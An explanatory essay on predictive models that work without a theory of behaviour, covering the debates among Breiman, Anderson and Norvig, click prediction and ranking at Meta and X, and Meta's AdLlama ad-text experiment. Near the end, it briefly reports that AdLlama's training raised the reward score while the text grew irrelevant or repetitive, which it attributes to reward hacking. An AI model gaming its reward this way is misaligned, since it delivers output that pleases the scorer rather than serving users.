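# Machine learning without theory: what predictive models achieve commercially and what they leave unexplained

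## What does it mean to predict behaviour without a theory of it?

Predictive modelling uses past data to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Online businesses use it to estimate how likely a person is to click an advertisement, finish a video or buy a pair of boots. A predictive model takes in recorded facts about the person, the item and the moment, and outputs a probability. It contains no theory of the behaviour, meaning no account of the causes or psychology behind it. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued for more than two decades about how much the lack of a theory matters, and the argument has spread from advertising to science.

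A shop has two advertisements for the same boot. One shows the boot on a snowy path, and the other shows it on a white background beside its price. Whenever a web page with a free slot loads, a program chooses which advertisement to display. It has a log of earlier displays, which records the advertisement, the device, the hour and whether a click followed. The program uses this log to calculate how likely the present visitor is to click each advertisement, and it displays the one with the higher chance. Nothing in the calculation represents snow, warmth or thrift, so renaming the advertisements 17 and 18 would not change any of the program's choices.

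The usual score for such a program is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks divided by the number of displays. A shop that cares about sales also counts conversions, the actions an advertiser wants after the click, such as a purchase or a sign-up. *Practical Guide to Controlled Experiments on the Web* (Kohavi, Henne and Sommerfield, 2007) defines the conversion rate for an online shop as the percentage of visits that include a purchase.

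### Prediction, causal effect and explanation

The shop's owner can ask three things about the price advertisement. "Will this visitor click on it?" calls for a prediction. "Would clicks rise if every visitor saw it?" calls for a causal effect, the difference that an action makes. "Why do people click on it?" calls for an explanation. An answer to one of these can easily pass for an answer to another. Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop has mostly shown the snow advertisement to new visitors and the price advertisement to returning customers, who click more on everything:

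| | New visitors | Returning customers | All displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow advertisement | 108 clicks in 9,000 (1.2%) | 52 clicks in 1,000 (5.2%) | 160 clicks in 10,000 (1.6%) |
| Price advertisement | 10 clicks in 1,000 (1.0%) | 450 clicks in 9,000 (5.0%) | 460 clicks in 10,000 (4.6%) |

The 4.6% forecast for the price advertisement is sound as long as the shop keeps distributing its advertisements this way, but it is wrong as advice about which advertisement to show. Showing the price advertisement to everyone would lower total clicks from 620 to 600, while showing the snow advertisement to everyone would raise them to 640.

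*Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests* (Kohavi and Longbotham, 2023) reports that Microsoft Office 365 users who see more error messages and suffer more crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. A model could use crashes to predict which customers will stay, but Microsoft would not keep more customers by making the software crash more often. The correlation arises because heavy users run into more faults and also have more reason to stay.

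The standard way to measure a causal effect online is an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. Chance decides who gets which version, so both groups have about the same proportions of new and returning customers, and any difference in clicks beyond what chance would produce must come from the version. In one test that Kohavi and Longbotham describe, Microsoft's search engine Bing added links within advertisements to particular parts of the advertiser's site. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement fell. The team then showed fewer advertisements per search to offset the space the links took up, and the feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year with a neutral effect on users.

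A test of this kind can identify a cause but does not explain how it works. In a talk on online experiments, Kohavi (2016) gave the example of James Lind's eighteenth-century trial of scurvy treatments, in which two sailors who got oranges and lemons every day recovered. Lind did not understand why the fruit worked, so he could not tell which changes to the remedy would ruin it. He went on to treat patients with lemon juice concentrated by heating, which destroys the vitamin C.

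The retailer Doctor FootCare lost 90% of its revenue after redesigning its checkout page. The new page differed from the old one in nine ways, but Kohavi and colleagues attribute the loss to a new box for a coupon code, which they say made buyers wonder whether they were paying too much. With the box removed, the new page's conversion rate was 6.5% higher than the old one's. Knowing only that one page beat another gives a designer little guidance, but this explanation, if it is right, applies to other checkout pages too.

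Still, firms have reason to distrust their own explanations. Kohavi and Longbotham report that only a third of the ideas tested on Microsoft's experimentation platform improved the measure they were meant to improve, although the teams had presumably believed in all of them.

### Two cultures of statistics

Developers fit a predictive model to one set of records, the training data, and test it on another, the held-out test data. If they tested it on the training data, a program that had merely stored those records would look perfect.

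The statistician Leo Breiman learned this routine as a consultant. In the mid-1970s the US Environmental Protection Agency wanted to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead. The project used five years of readings on more than 450 weather variables for training and another two years for testing. Breiman considered it a failure because the final equations gave too many false alarms. A later project to detect chlorine in a compound from its mass spectrum (a chart of the weights of its fragments) used 25,000 compounds for training and reached 95% accuracy on 5,000 others.

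In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) used this experience to criticise the statistics profession. He estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to a "data modeling culture". They assumed a formula for how nature produced the data, estimated its parameters and drew conclusions from them, but those conclusions were about the formula and may be false of nature. The other 2% treated the mechanism as unknown and looked for any algorithm that predicted well. On one letter-recognition data set, a single decision tree, which a person can follow branch by branch, got 12.4% of test cases wrong. A random forest, in which many partly randomised trees vote, got 3.4% wrong. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

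Breiman also doubted that the simple formulas explained as much as their users thought. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five of 30 variables for an equation, and many of the resulting equations fit almost equally well but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter.

Researchers can predict without a theory and still seek understanding. Breiman named two goals for statistics, predicting outcomes and learning how nature links inputs to them, and advised pursuing accuracy first and then trying "to understand why". The successful chlorine model also relied on chemistry, since its 1,500 yes-or-no questions drew on research into the marks chlorine leaves in a spectrum.

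Neither of the two goals separately covers the effects of action, a point David Cox pressed in a reply printed with the paper. He accepted that a purely empirical method can be best when new cases closely resemble old ones, as in short-term flood forecasting. But people often want to know what would happen if something changed, such as if the medical use of X-rays were cut by 10%. Cox thought such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. In his rejoinder, Breiman quoted this passage and added "I agree", but he rejected Cox's general preference for formal models.

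Why should a model without a theory ever beat one with a correct theory? Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, answers with a standard decomposition of a prediction's expected squared error:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the part of prediction error that no model can remove. Bias is the error from using a wrong formula, and variance is the error from estimating the formula on a limited sample. Someone testing a theory wants the smallest possible bias, while someone predicting wants the smallest total error and will accept a wrong formula if it reduces variance more than it increases bias.

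Suppose the boot shop runs a new advertisement with a true CTR of 1.2%, while the average across all its advertisements is 1.0%. After 100 displays, the advertisement's own record is nearly useless because its standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. An analyst who falsely assumes that all advertisements are equally attractive will predict 1.0% and miss by only 0.2 points. The false assumption predicts better until about 3,000 displays, when the record's standard error has also fallen to about 0.2 points. After that, the record predicts better, and the shop can drop the assumption without replacing it with a theory.

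Explanation and prediction also call for different inputs. An explanation of a wine's quality should include the barrel it aged in, because the barrel is one of the causes. A forecast made for a merchant while the grapes are still on the vine cannot use that information. A predictor also need not be a cause, as long as it is correlated with the outcome and available in time.

Shmueli nonetheless wanted scientists to make more predictions, to improve their theories. If a purely predictive model is far more accurate than a theory's own model, the theory has missed something in the data. Few researchers were checking for this when Shmueli and a colleague reviewed 1,072 papers published in two leading information-systems journals from 1990 to 2006. They found 52 empirical papers that made predictive claims, and only seven of those did the predictive modelling or testing properly.

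### Anderson's larger claim

The best-known statement that theory is dispensable is "The End of Theory", an essay in *Wired* by the journalist Chris Anderson (2008), then the magazine's editor. It makes one claim about commerce and a much stronger one about science. The commercial claim is that Google "conquered the advertising world with nothing more than applied mathematics", matching advertisements to pages without assumptions about either. Anderson then wrote, "The big target here isn't advertising, though. It's science." With enough data, the essay continued, the cycle of hypothesis, model and test becomes obsolete, and correlation supersedes causation.

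The commercial claim is largely right about prediction, but it leaves out how such firms decide what to change. Kohavi and Longbotham cite the writer Jim Manzi's count that only about 10% of Google's controlled experiments led to business changes. A company that could rely on correlations alone would not need the experiments. Even complete success in advertising would not establish the claim about science, because a seller of advertising space can profit from knowing who will click, while a biologist usually wants to know what a gene does.

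Anderson's leading scientific example has the same weakness. The geneticist Craig Venter had sequenced DNA from seawater and air and found thousands of unknown species, each identified only by a sequence unlike any in the database. Anderson conceded that Venter could say almost nothing about how these organisms look or live, which is what a biologist would ask next.

Anderson supported his argument by quoting Peter Norvig, Google's research director: "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." Norvig rejected the remark in *All we want are the facts, ma'am*: "That's a silly statement, I didn't say it, and I disagree with it." *Wired*'s fact-checkers had asked him about a similar sentence before publication. He had told them that the line in his talk was the statistician George Box's maxim that all models are wrong but some are useful, and that his point was to have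 computers learn models from data instead of having people derive them laboriously. According to Norvig, Anderson later explained that he "was going for a reaction."

Besides objecting to the misquotation, Norvig argued that even a simple forecast relies on assumptions, which he calls theory. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 throws, predicting that it will land heads about half the time in future assumes that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold doesn't affect coin tosses. An advertising model depends heavily on such assumptions, but it can do without a fuller theory of why people click.

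The computer scientist Fernando Pereira wrote, in remarks reprinted in the blog post *Chris Anderson* (2008), that the computational biology Anderson admired rests on statistical models of the genome and of evolutionary relationships. Without constraints drawn from scientific theories, he added, the number-crunching would only memorise the data.

*The End of Theory?*, an early reply on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, addressed the error about causation. More data removes coincidences, which Anderson had treated as the danger in a correlation, but it does not show what causes what. If people who eat spinach are stronger, spinach may build muscle, or people in poor health may dislike it. They may dislike it because it harms them, in which case urging everyone to eat it would do damage. Anderson described physics as drifting into speculation for lack of experiments,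 and the reply took this as a sign that theorists need data. It concluded that theory and experiment "advance in tandem", so a flood of data should bring more theory.

### What the engineers claimed

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) argued that in work on language, simple models with a great deal of data beat elaborate models with less. Its main example was the n-gram model, essentially a huge table of how often short sequences of words occur. Translation programs had once used intricate grammatical rules, but by 2009 they relied mostly on stored pairs of phrases and added a general rule only where it worked better, as with dates and numbers. A program that filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs did poorly when it had thousands of pictures to use and quite well when it had millions.

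"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" attributes the success of speech recognition and translation to the enormous number of examples people produce by transcribing and translating every day for their own purposes. Sentence parsing has no such supply, so experts have to label examples by hand. Advertising clicks are also plentiful, since each display of an advertisement adds a record of whether someone clicked, but most sciences have no comparable source of data.

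A decade later, in *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019) made the broadest version of the engineering argument. He argued that over 70 years researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped in the short run, but that these programs later lost to general methods that used more computation. Chess programs that searched huge numbers of positions overtook programs that encoded human insight, and the same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

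Sutton was giving advice about how to build capable machines, not suggesting that scientists stop explaining things. He wanted machines "that can discover like we can". Board games are also an easier case than customers, because a chess program has the rules and can work out the position that any move would produce. No such rules exist for shoppers, so a shop that wants to know what effect a new advertisement would have has to try it.

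### Prediction as a test for psychology

Psychology is the obvious place to look for the theory that advertising models lack, but the psychologists Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argue in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology* that the field's near-total focus on causes has filled it with intricate theories whose power to predict behaviour is slight or unknown. They recommend using the tools of machine learning. According to *Making the Case for Prediction Over Explanation*, from the Association for Psychological Science, they see the field's many failed replications as failed predictions, because researchers fitted their models to one experiment's data and the models did not hold in the next.

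The same report cites a 2013 study in which Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the Facebook "likes" of 58,000 users to predict party affiliation and other traits. They distinguished Democrats from Republicans with 85% accuracy, without needing to know why a given page appealed to one party's supporters.

Yarkoni and Westfall's conclusion is much milder than Anderson's. They expect that more attention to prediction will eventually improve our understanding of behaviour, and they note that researchers can probe a fitted model to see whether its output depends on a few large influences or many small ones. The philosopher Ed Erwin, commenting on the report, objected that a successful forecast supports a theory only once researchers have ruled out equally credible rivals that make the same forecast.

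## How does a model raise click-through rates without knowing why people click?

An advertising system can raise its click-through rate by changing who sees which advertisement, even if the advertisements stay the same. Suppose half of the boot shop's visitors click the snow advertisement 2% of the time and the price advertisement 0.5% of the time, and the other half do the reverse. Showing either advertisement to everyone gives a click-through rate of 1.25%. Showing each visitor the better of the two gives 2%, a rise of 60%. To get this gain, the shop needs a recorded fact that separates the two halves, such as the device or the last page visited, but it doesn't need to know why that fact separates them.

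Large platforms have to choose from millions of items within milliseconds for each visitor. Their systems log what people do, retrieve a manageable set of candidates for each visitor, score them, choose among them by an auction or a weighted sum, display the winners and add the results to the log. Engineers then test the next version of the model against the current one.

### Logging and retrieval

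Meta's advertising system keeps a history of each person's actions, according to *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Each entry holds the time, the type of action (such as a view or a purchase), the item's identifier, where in the service the action took place and sometimes a numerical description of the content. The system combines this history with facts about the advertisement and the moment.

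No platform can run its best model on every item for every visitor. X, formerly Twitter, gathers candidate posts for its "For You" feed from two sources, according to the documentation that X (2026) published with its code. One program collects recent posts from accounts the person follows. The other searches posts from other accounts using two neural networks, which are programs made of layers of adjustable numbers. One network turns the person's history into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for each post. The program multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the posts with the highest totals become candidates.

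For example, a person with the embedding (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.74 with a post at (0.8, 0.2) and only 0.18 with a post at (0.1, 0.9). Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, and training sets their values. Nobody decides that the first entry should stand for hiking, and many entries have no meaning a person could name. A post's embedding doesn't depend on who is reading, so a platform can compute it in advance.

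X then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen and posts from accounts the person has blocked or muted. The remaining candidates go to the ranking model.

### Scoring

Logistic regression is the simplest standard way to estimate the chance of a click. It gives each recorded fact a weight, adds up the weights of the facts that apply, and converts the sum z into a probability p between 0 and 1:

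z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is 1 if a fact applies and 0 if it doesn't, each w is the fact's weight, and b is the value of z when none of the facts apply. Suppose the boot shop's model has b = −4.6, a weight of 1.5 for returning customers and a weight of 0.2 for evening visits. A new visitor in the morning has z = −4.6, which gives a predicted CTR of 1.0%. A returning customer in the evening has z = −2.9, which gives 5.2%.

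The weights come from training, and training needs a penalty for bad predictions. The usual penalty is the log loss, where y is 1 if the person clicked and 0 if not:

log loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

The loss for the 5.2% prediction is about 2.95 if the returning customer clicks and about 0.05 if not. If the true click rate is q, the long-run average loss from predicting p is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero shows that the minimum is at p = q, so exaggerating or understating the chance of a click increases the average loss.

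Training lowers the loss through a long series of small corrections, a method called gradient descent. In logistic regression, after each display, the program changes the weight of every fact that applied by a small multiple of y − p. When the prediction is 5.2%, a click raises those weights by 0.948 of a step, and a display without a click lowers them by 0.052 of a step. If such customers really click 5.2% of the time, the increases and decreases cancel out on average and the weights settle. If they click more often, the weights rise until the predictions match the actual rate. The program learns nothing else about returning customers, and the same arithmetic would work for predicting tumours or unpaid loans.

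### Measuring the quality of the scores

Accuracy is a poor measure of a click-prediction model. If 2% of displays lead to a click, a model that always predicts "no click" is right 98% of the time but useless for choosing advertisements.

Log loss is a better measure, but it depends heavily on how rare clicks are. A model that predicts the overall click rate for everyone has an average loss equal to the entropy of that rate. At a base rate of 2%, the entropy is −(0.02 ln 0.02 + 0.98 ln 0.98), or about 0.098 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At a base rate of 0.2%, it is only about 0.014. Such a model can therefore get a lower loss on rarely clicked advertisements than a much better model gets on popular ones.

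Meta's engineers correct for this with normalised entropy:

normalised entropy = average log loss / entropy of the base rate

A normalised entropy of 1 means the model does no better than always predicting the base rate, and lower scores are better. At a 2% base rate, a model with a loss of 0.088 has a normalised entropy of about 0.90, so it has removed about a tenth of the uncertainty that the base rate leaves.

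Very small improvements matter at Meta's scale. Xiong and colleagues treat a relative reduction of 0.02% as statistically significant and large enough to measurably affect revenue. A model at 0.90 would fall to 0.89982. Its predictions about any one person would remain almost as uncertain as before, but the system applies the improvement to an enormous number of displays.

### Choosing by auction

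Meta uses its predicted click probabilities to rank advertisements and set prices in an auction. In a common form of auction, advertisers bid an amount per click, and the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted click-through rate (CTR) to estimate what a display is worth. A $2.00 bid with a predicted CTR of 1% is worth $0.020 per display, so it loses to a $1.00 bid with a predicted CTR of 2.5%, which is worth $0.025. If the winning advertiser pays only enough to keep the slot, the price is $0.80 per click, because 2.5% of $0.80 is $0.020.

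An auction needs predicted probabilities that are accurate as well as correctly ranked. If the model predicted a CTR of 1.5% for the winner instead of 2.5%, it would still correctly rank that advertisement as the more clickable of the two, but a display would appear to be worth only $0.015. The slot would go to the $2.00 bidder, and the platform would give up a display worth $0.025 for one worth $0.020.

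### Choosing by weighted sum

Ordinary posts come without bids, so a platform has to decide for itself how much each kind of response is worth. X's model predicts 15 actions for each post. They include liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo and following the author, and also blocking, muting and reporting the author or post. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

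Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5.0.

A change like this can reorder a feed even if every prediction stays the same. Take two posts, give a like a weight of 1, and ignore the other actions. The probabilities here are invented:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with replies at 13.5 | Score with replies at 5.0 |
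|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.235 | **0.150** |
| Political argument | 4% | 2% | **0.310** | 0.140 |

The argument ranks higher under the old weight, and the photo ranks higher under the new one. A model can estimate the chance of a reply from data, but someone at X has to decide how much a reply should count.

After scoring the posts, X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and adjusts those of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow. It then takes the highest-scoring posts and runs a last check for deleted posts, spam and violence.

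### New data and the next version

Meta continuously trains its largest advertising model on new examples to keep it up to date. These examples record only how people responded to the advertisements the system selected, so they are not a random sample and do not show how the same people would have responded to the advertisements it rejected.

Partly for this reason, a better score on logged data is not enough to justify replacing a model. The old model selected the displays in the log, and the new model would select different ones. Developers therefore use normalised entropy to pick promising versions and A/B tests to measure what happens when those versions select the displays. The system that Xiong and colleagues describe improved on both measures, reducing normalised entropy by 0.25% and raising conversions by 4.3% in A/B tests.

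### From hand-built features to sequences of actions

Logistic regression can only add up the inputs, or features, it receives. If the price advertisement does well with returning customers and badly with new ones, the model can't represent this until someone adds a feature for the combination "returning customer and price advertisement". Engineers therefore spent much of their effort inventing features. The ranking model that Twitter made public in March 2023 was a neural network, but it still used several thousand features describing users, authors, posts and past engagement.

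Engineers can put theories of behaviour into a model by building features by hand. An engineer who suspects that people buy boots after booking a ski trip can add a feature for recent ski bookings. But summary features discard information, such as the order of events. "Three boot views and one boot purchase this month" describes both a person who looked three times and then bought a pair, and a person who bought a pair and has since looked at three more. The second person is probably more likely to buy another pair.

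Newer systems read the sequence of actions directly, using a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The network turns each past action into an embedding. Then, in a step called attention, it calculates how relevant each action is to the advertisement being considered and averages the embeddings, giving more weight to the more relevant actions. For a boot advertisement, a view of hiking socks last week might get a large weight and a music video almost none, while the reverse might be true for a concert advertisement. Further layers repeat the process on the results, which lets the network pick up combinations of actions that nobody listed in advance.

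When Xiong and colleagues varied the number of past actions from 200 to 1,600, longer histories improved predictions for every model they tried, and deeper models gained more. The models spread their attention over the whole history, not just the latest events.

The mix of actions in the history also affects the result. The researchers tried several splits between advertisement views and conversions in a history with room for 1,000 actions, and an even split worked best. Using only conversions raised normalised entropy by 0.105%, and using only views raised it by 0.15%. Their explanation for this finding is that conversions are informative but rare, so a history made up entirely of conversions reaches back to purchases that may no longer reflect what the person wants. Each view is less informative, but views are recent.

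X made the same change. Its ranking model is adapted from Grok-1, a language model that the AI company xAI had released openly, and it learns from each person's history of likes, replies and shares. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) quotes Elon Musk, X's owner, as having said that a "lightweight version of Grok" would replace the recommendation algorithm.

### Meta's two-stage design

A transformer that processes thousands of past actions is too slow to run every time someone opens an app. Meta's ranker handles trillions of requests a day, and its time limit restricts it to a few layers and about 400 past actions of each type.

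Xiong and colleagues' system, LLaTTE, gets around the limit by splitting the work between two models. A large user model runs in the background, mostly after a person buys something or completes another conversion. It compresses a long history of the person's actions into a stored embedding of 2,048 numbers. When the person next opens Facebook, a small ranker combines this embedding with recent actions and the details of each candidate advertisement. The user model does more than 45 times as much computation on the sequence of actions as the ranker, yet Xiong and colleagues measured no increase in the time taken by the slowest 1% of rankings.

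The split limits how much the ranker gains from the user model, because the user model has to summarise a person's history before anyone knows which advertisements will compete for the slot. Knowing that someone looked at hiking socks helps predict whether they will click on an advertisement for boots but not one for perfume, and the same summary has to serve for both. Only about half of an improvement in the user model carries over to the ranker; in one comparison, 0.14% became 0.07%. This is still a good result, since Xiong and colleagues put the usual share for such designs at 25% to 30%.

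LLaTTE's approach to sequences is now a core part of the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), the large model behind advertising on Facebook and Instagram. GEM has trillions of parameters in its embedding tables and billions in the rest of the network. Meta trains it on several thousand graphics processors and quadrupled the computation used in training over 12 months.

GEM improves ad selection mainly by helping to train hundreds of smaller models that serve users directly. In a technique called knowledge distillation, a small model trains on GEM's predictions as well as on real outcomes. GEM's predictions can go out of date, so Meta adds a component that corrects them with the latest outcomes before the small model trains on them. Small models can also reuse parts of GEM.

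### Predictable gains from more computation

Xiong and colleagues wanted to know how much accuracy additional computation would buy. Each configuration in their experiments trained on 30 billion examples from Meta's traffic. They found that the change in normalised entropy closely followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the computation C:

change in normalised entropy = −α log₁₀ C + β

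The slope α depends on what the engineers enlarge, and β is a constant. For the user model, α was about 0.1 whether the engineers added layers, widened them or lengthened the history. Ten times as much computation on the sequence therefore reduced normalised entropy by about 0.1%, five times the smallest change that Meta considers significant. The next 0.1% would take another tenfold increase, but the company can estimate the gain before paying for the computation. In August 2026, Meta reported that the trend showed no sign of levelling off.

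The improvement also depends on where in the network the computation goes. Among four representative designs, a network with two very wide layers used the most computation and improved the least, by 0.08%. A network with eight layers, each a quarter as wide, improved by 0.17% with less than two-thirds of the computation.

The scaling law has a further condition, which concerns what the model knows about the items. In the simplest set-up, each past action contains only an identifier, like the numbers 17 and 18 that could replace the names of the boot shop's advertisements. Xiong and colleagues compared this with a version that also had content features, embeddings that Llama language models and other programs had produced from the items' text and images. Changes are relative to the one-layer model with content features, and lower is better:

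| | One layer | Four layers | Gain from three more layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers only | +0.06% | −0.01% | 0.07 points |
| Identifiers and content features | 0.00% | −0.118% | 0.118 points |

They conclude that content features are a "prerequisite" for effective scaling and that a larger model without them mostly memorises patterns of identifiers. "Prerequisite" is a little strong, because the extra layers still brought an improvement more than three times Meta's threshold for significance without content features. The improvement was about 70% larger when those features were included.

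Content features help most with new advertisements, which have no record of clicks. A model given only identifiers can't connect a new boot advertisement with anything in a person's history. If the model also has an embedding of the picture and text, it can treat the new advertisement like earlier ones with similar embeddings. The embedding carries information about what the advertisement depicts but doesn't explain why that appeals to people.

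### What people still decide

X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system". Features here are the inputs from which the ranking model learns what is relevant to a person, and many decisions outside the model are still made by hand. People at X chose the 15 actions to predict, the weight of each, how old a post may be and how sharply to mark down repeated authors. An update in May 2026 added programs that detect spam, sort posts into categories and enforce the platform's rules. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on advertising, pointed out that X left out the weights when it first released the code in January 2026. Readers could therefore see the form of the scoring rule but not how much each action counted.

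Some technical decisions also rest on assumptions about people. X's ranking model scores each post separately from the other candidates. The stated reason is that a post then gets the same score whatever other posts it is ranked with, so the system can store the score for reuse. But this design treats a post's appeal as independent of the posts around it, and readers may well tire of a fifth post on the same subject. X corrects for one case of this with a rule that lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors, which it had to add separately because the model cannot learn it.

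### Is machine learning free of theory?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether anyone can do machine learning without theory. Their debate is mostly about scientific uses, but much of it also applies to advertising.

Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that no scientific use of machine learning is free of theory, by which Andrews means any domain knowledge or conception of the thing under study. The argument begins with David Hume's point that observations alone cannot justify induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. Even treating several events as instances of the same thing requires a concept of that thing. In an advertising log, for instance, someone has to decide whether an accidental tap on a phone counts as a click.

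Andrews finds mathematical support in the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996. If every possible world is equally likely, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other. Suppose the boot shop's log covers only phones and laptops, and a visitor arrives on a tablet. The visitor clicks in half of the possible worlds that fit the log. An algorithm that treats tablets like phones will do well only if tablet users really do click like phone users, which the log can't show. Andrews concedes that the philosophical meaning of the theorems is disputed.

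Two cases illustrate what Andrews thinks is at stake. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, draws on a great deal of biology. Its developers gave it comparisons between evolutionarily related proteins and penalised predictions that broke the known geometry of chemical bonds. The other case is a popular way of analysing gene activity that compresses measurements of thousands of genes per cell into a two-dimensional plot. Its users recommended it as data-driven and free of human bias. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter applied such a method to data whose simple structure they already knew. The plot obscured that structure and showed groups that did not exist.

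Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2026), in *Machine learning and theory-ladenness*, reject the view that theory is unavoidable at every stage. They agree that scientists need theory to use a model, because someone has to interpret its output, but argue that developers may not need it to build and train one. The August 2025 preprint calls a step "theory-indifferent" if a developer can carry it out without referring to the theory of the field, though the developer may still choose to use it.

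A standard epidemic model divides a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered or died, with equations for how people move from one group to the next. Writing these equations requires a theory of how infections spread. Economists who want to use them for financial risk must first argue that risk spreads between firms much as a disease spreads between people. By contrast, a developer who has trained an image-recognition network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans can retrain it to look for arthritis in knee scans. According to Termine and colleagues, this requires new data and perhaps some technical adjustments, but no theory of arthritis.

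Termine and colleagues also point to the decline of hand-built features. Researchers who used older methods to predict psychiatric disorders from brain scans chose measurements such as cortical thickness because neuroscience suggested they were relevant. Newer networks learn their own features from the pixels. Termine and colleagues accept that AlphaFold's developers used a lot of theory, but deny that one success with theory shows that theory is necessary.

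Engineers have adapted methods from language modelling to rank posts and predict purchases without needing a hypothesis about why people buy things. X adapted a language model to rank posts, and Meta's engineers applied transformers and scaling laws to predict purchases. The log loss they minimise would work equally well for predicting disease.

Termine and colleagues, however, do not count collecting and preparing data as part of building a model, arguing that different specialists usually do this work and that many models share the same data sets. That fits public databases in biology better than it fits an advertising platform, where the company decides what to log and its own models select the displays that produce the next data. Termine and colleagues also judge models by their accuracy on new data that resemble the training data, so their argument does not show that a model built without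 theory will stay accurate when conditions change.

Andrews's argument from induction shows that a learning program needs assumptions, but these can be very general, such as that people with similar histories will behave similarly. Norvig found the same kind of assumption in the forecast of a coin toss. Such an assumption counts as theory in Andrews's broad sense, but it does not explain what makes people click.

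According to an earlier draft by Termine and colleagues, the philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch took a middle position in 2015. He argued that framing a problem requires theory, because someone must choose variables relevant to the question, but that fitting the model does not, because the method presupposes no causal connections between the variables. This describes advertising well, since people decide to predict clicks and record past purchases, and the training procedure then fits the model without any hypothesis about motives.

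A model can also pick up theory that nobody deliberately put into it, which Termine and colleagues call "theory-infection". For example, biologists organise their databases using biological concepts, and a model trained on the data inherits those concepts. Meta's content features may have a similar effect. Language models learn from text in which people describe what boots are for and why they bought a pair, so a ranking model that uses the language models' embeddings may pick up some common-sense psychology.

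Since developers can build accurate models without theory, Termine and colleagues think philosophers should now ask whether developers ought to use theory anyway. Some machine-learning researchers already argue that they should, because they expect models with built-in knowledge of a field to perform better on data unlike their training data.

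## How large are the commercial gains, and what do the figures measure?

Most figures for the value of predictive models come from the platforms that run them, often as a single percentage with no description of the test behind it. The best-documented case is AdLlama, a language model that writes advertisements instead of choosing among them. Meta trained it on past click-through rates (CTRs) and tested it in a ten-week experiment with nearly 35,000 advertisers, which Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*. All five researchers worked at Meta.

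### Training a language model on clicks

Text Generation, a tool in Meta's advertising software, suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them, and can run up to five versions of the same advertisement. The first model behind the tool, released in November 2023, learned to imitate rewrites that a larger language model had written under common copywriting instructions such as "make actionable" and "pose as a question". Meta then built a second version of the model that also learned from rewrites by human contractors.

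Both versions depended on copywriters' beliefs about what makes people respond. AdLlama started from the second version but was then trained further on records of what people had clicked.

The researchers used records from advertisers who had tried several texts with the same image, title and audience. Any two texts that an advertiser tried in this way make a pair, and the one with the higher click-through rate is the winner. Raw click-through rates would have been a poor guide, because a restaurant and an estate agent get different rates whatever they write. The researchers kept only English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters with at least 2,000 displays each, which left about 7 million pairs.

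They used the pairs to train a reward model, a program that gives any advertising text a score r. The scores of two texts determine the predicted probability P that the first gets the higher CTR:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

This is the logistic regression formula, with the difference in scores in place of z. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 0.5 gives 62%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible. A model trained to predict each text's CTR directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

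The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of pairs held out from training, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the shortfall from 100% is due to chance in the recorded click-through rates. If two texts have true rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and each is displayed 2,000 times, the better text will have the higher recorded rate only about 64% of the time. Even a model that always picked the better text would therefore match the recorded winner in only about 64% of such pairs.

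In the last stage, the language model writes new versions of real advertisements, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of text that score well more likely. Training tries to maximise the average of

reward − β × divergence − α × length

The divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. Penalising it helps prevent training from raising the score by moving the model away from ordinary language. The researchers added the length penalty because the model tended to write longer and longer texts. The constants β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

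Even with the penalties, the text eventually became irrelevant or repetitive while the score kept rising. The likely cause is reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in the program that scores it. The researchers therefore relied on a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small number of human judgements of the text to choose which stage of training to use.

### The AdLlama experiment

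From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to AdLlama or the second imitation model. The researchers compared the two groups' click-through rates on Facebook's mobile feed. They included every new advertisement designed to prompt an immediate response, such as a click or a purchase, whether or not the advertiser had used the suggested text.

| | Imitation model | AdLlama | Difference |
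|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers | 17,632 | 17,217 | |
| CTR, all displays pooled | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% |
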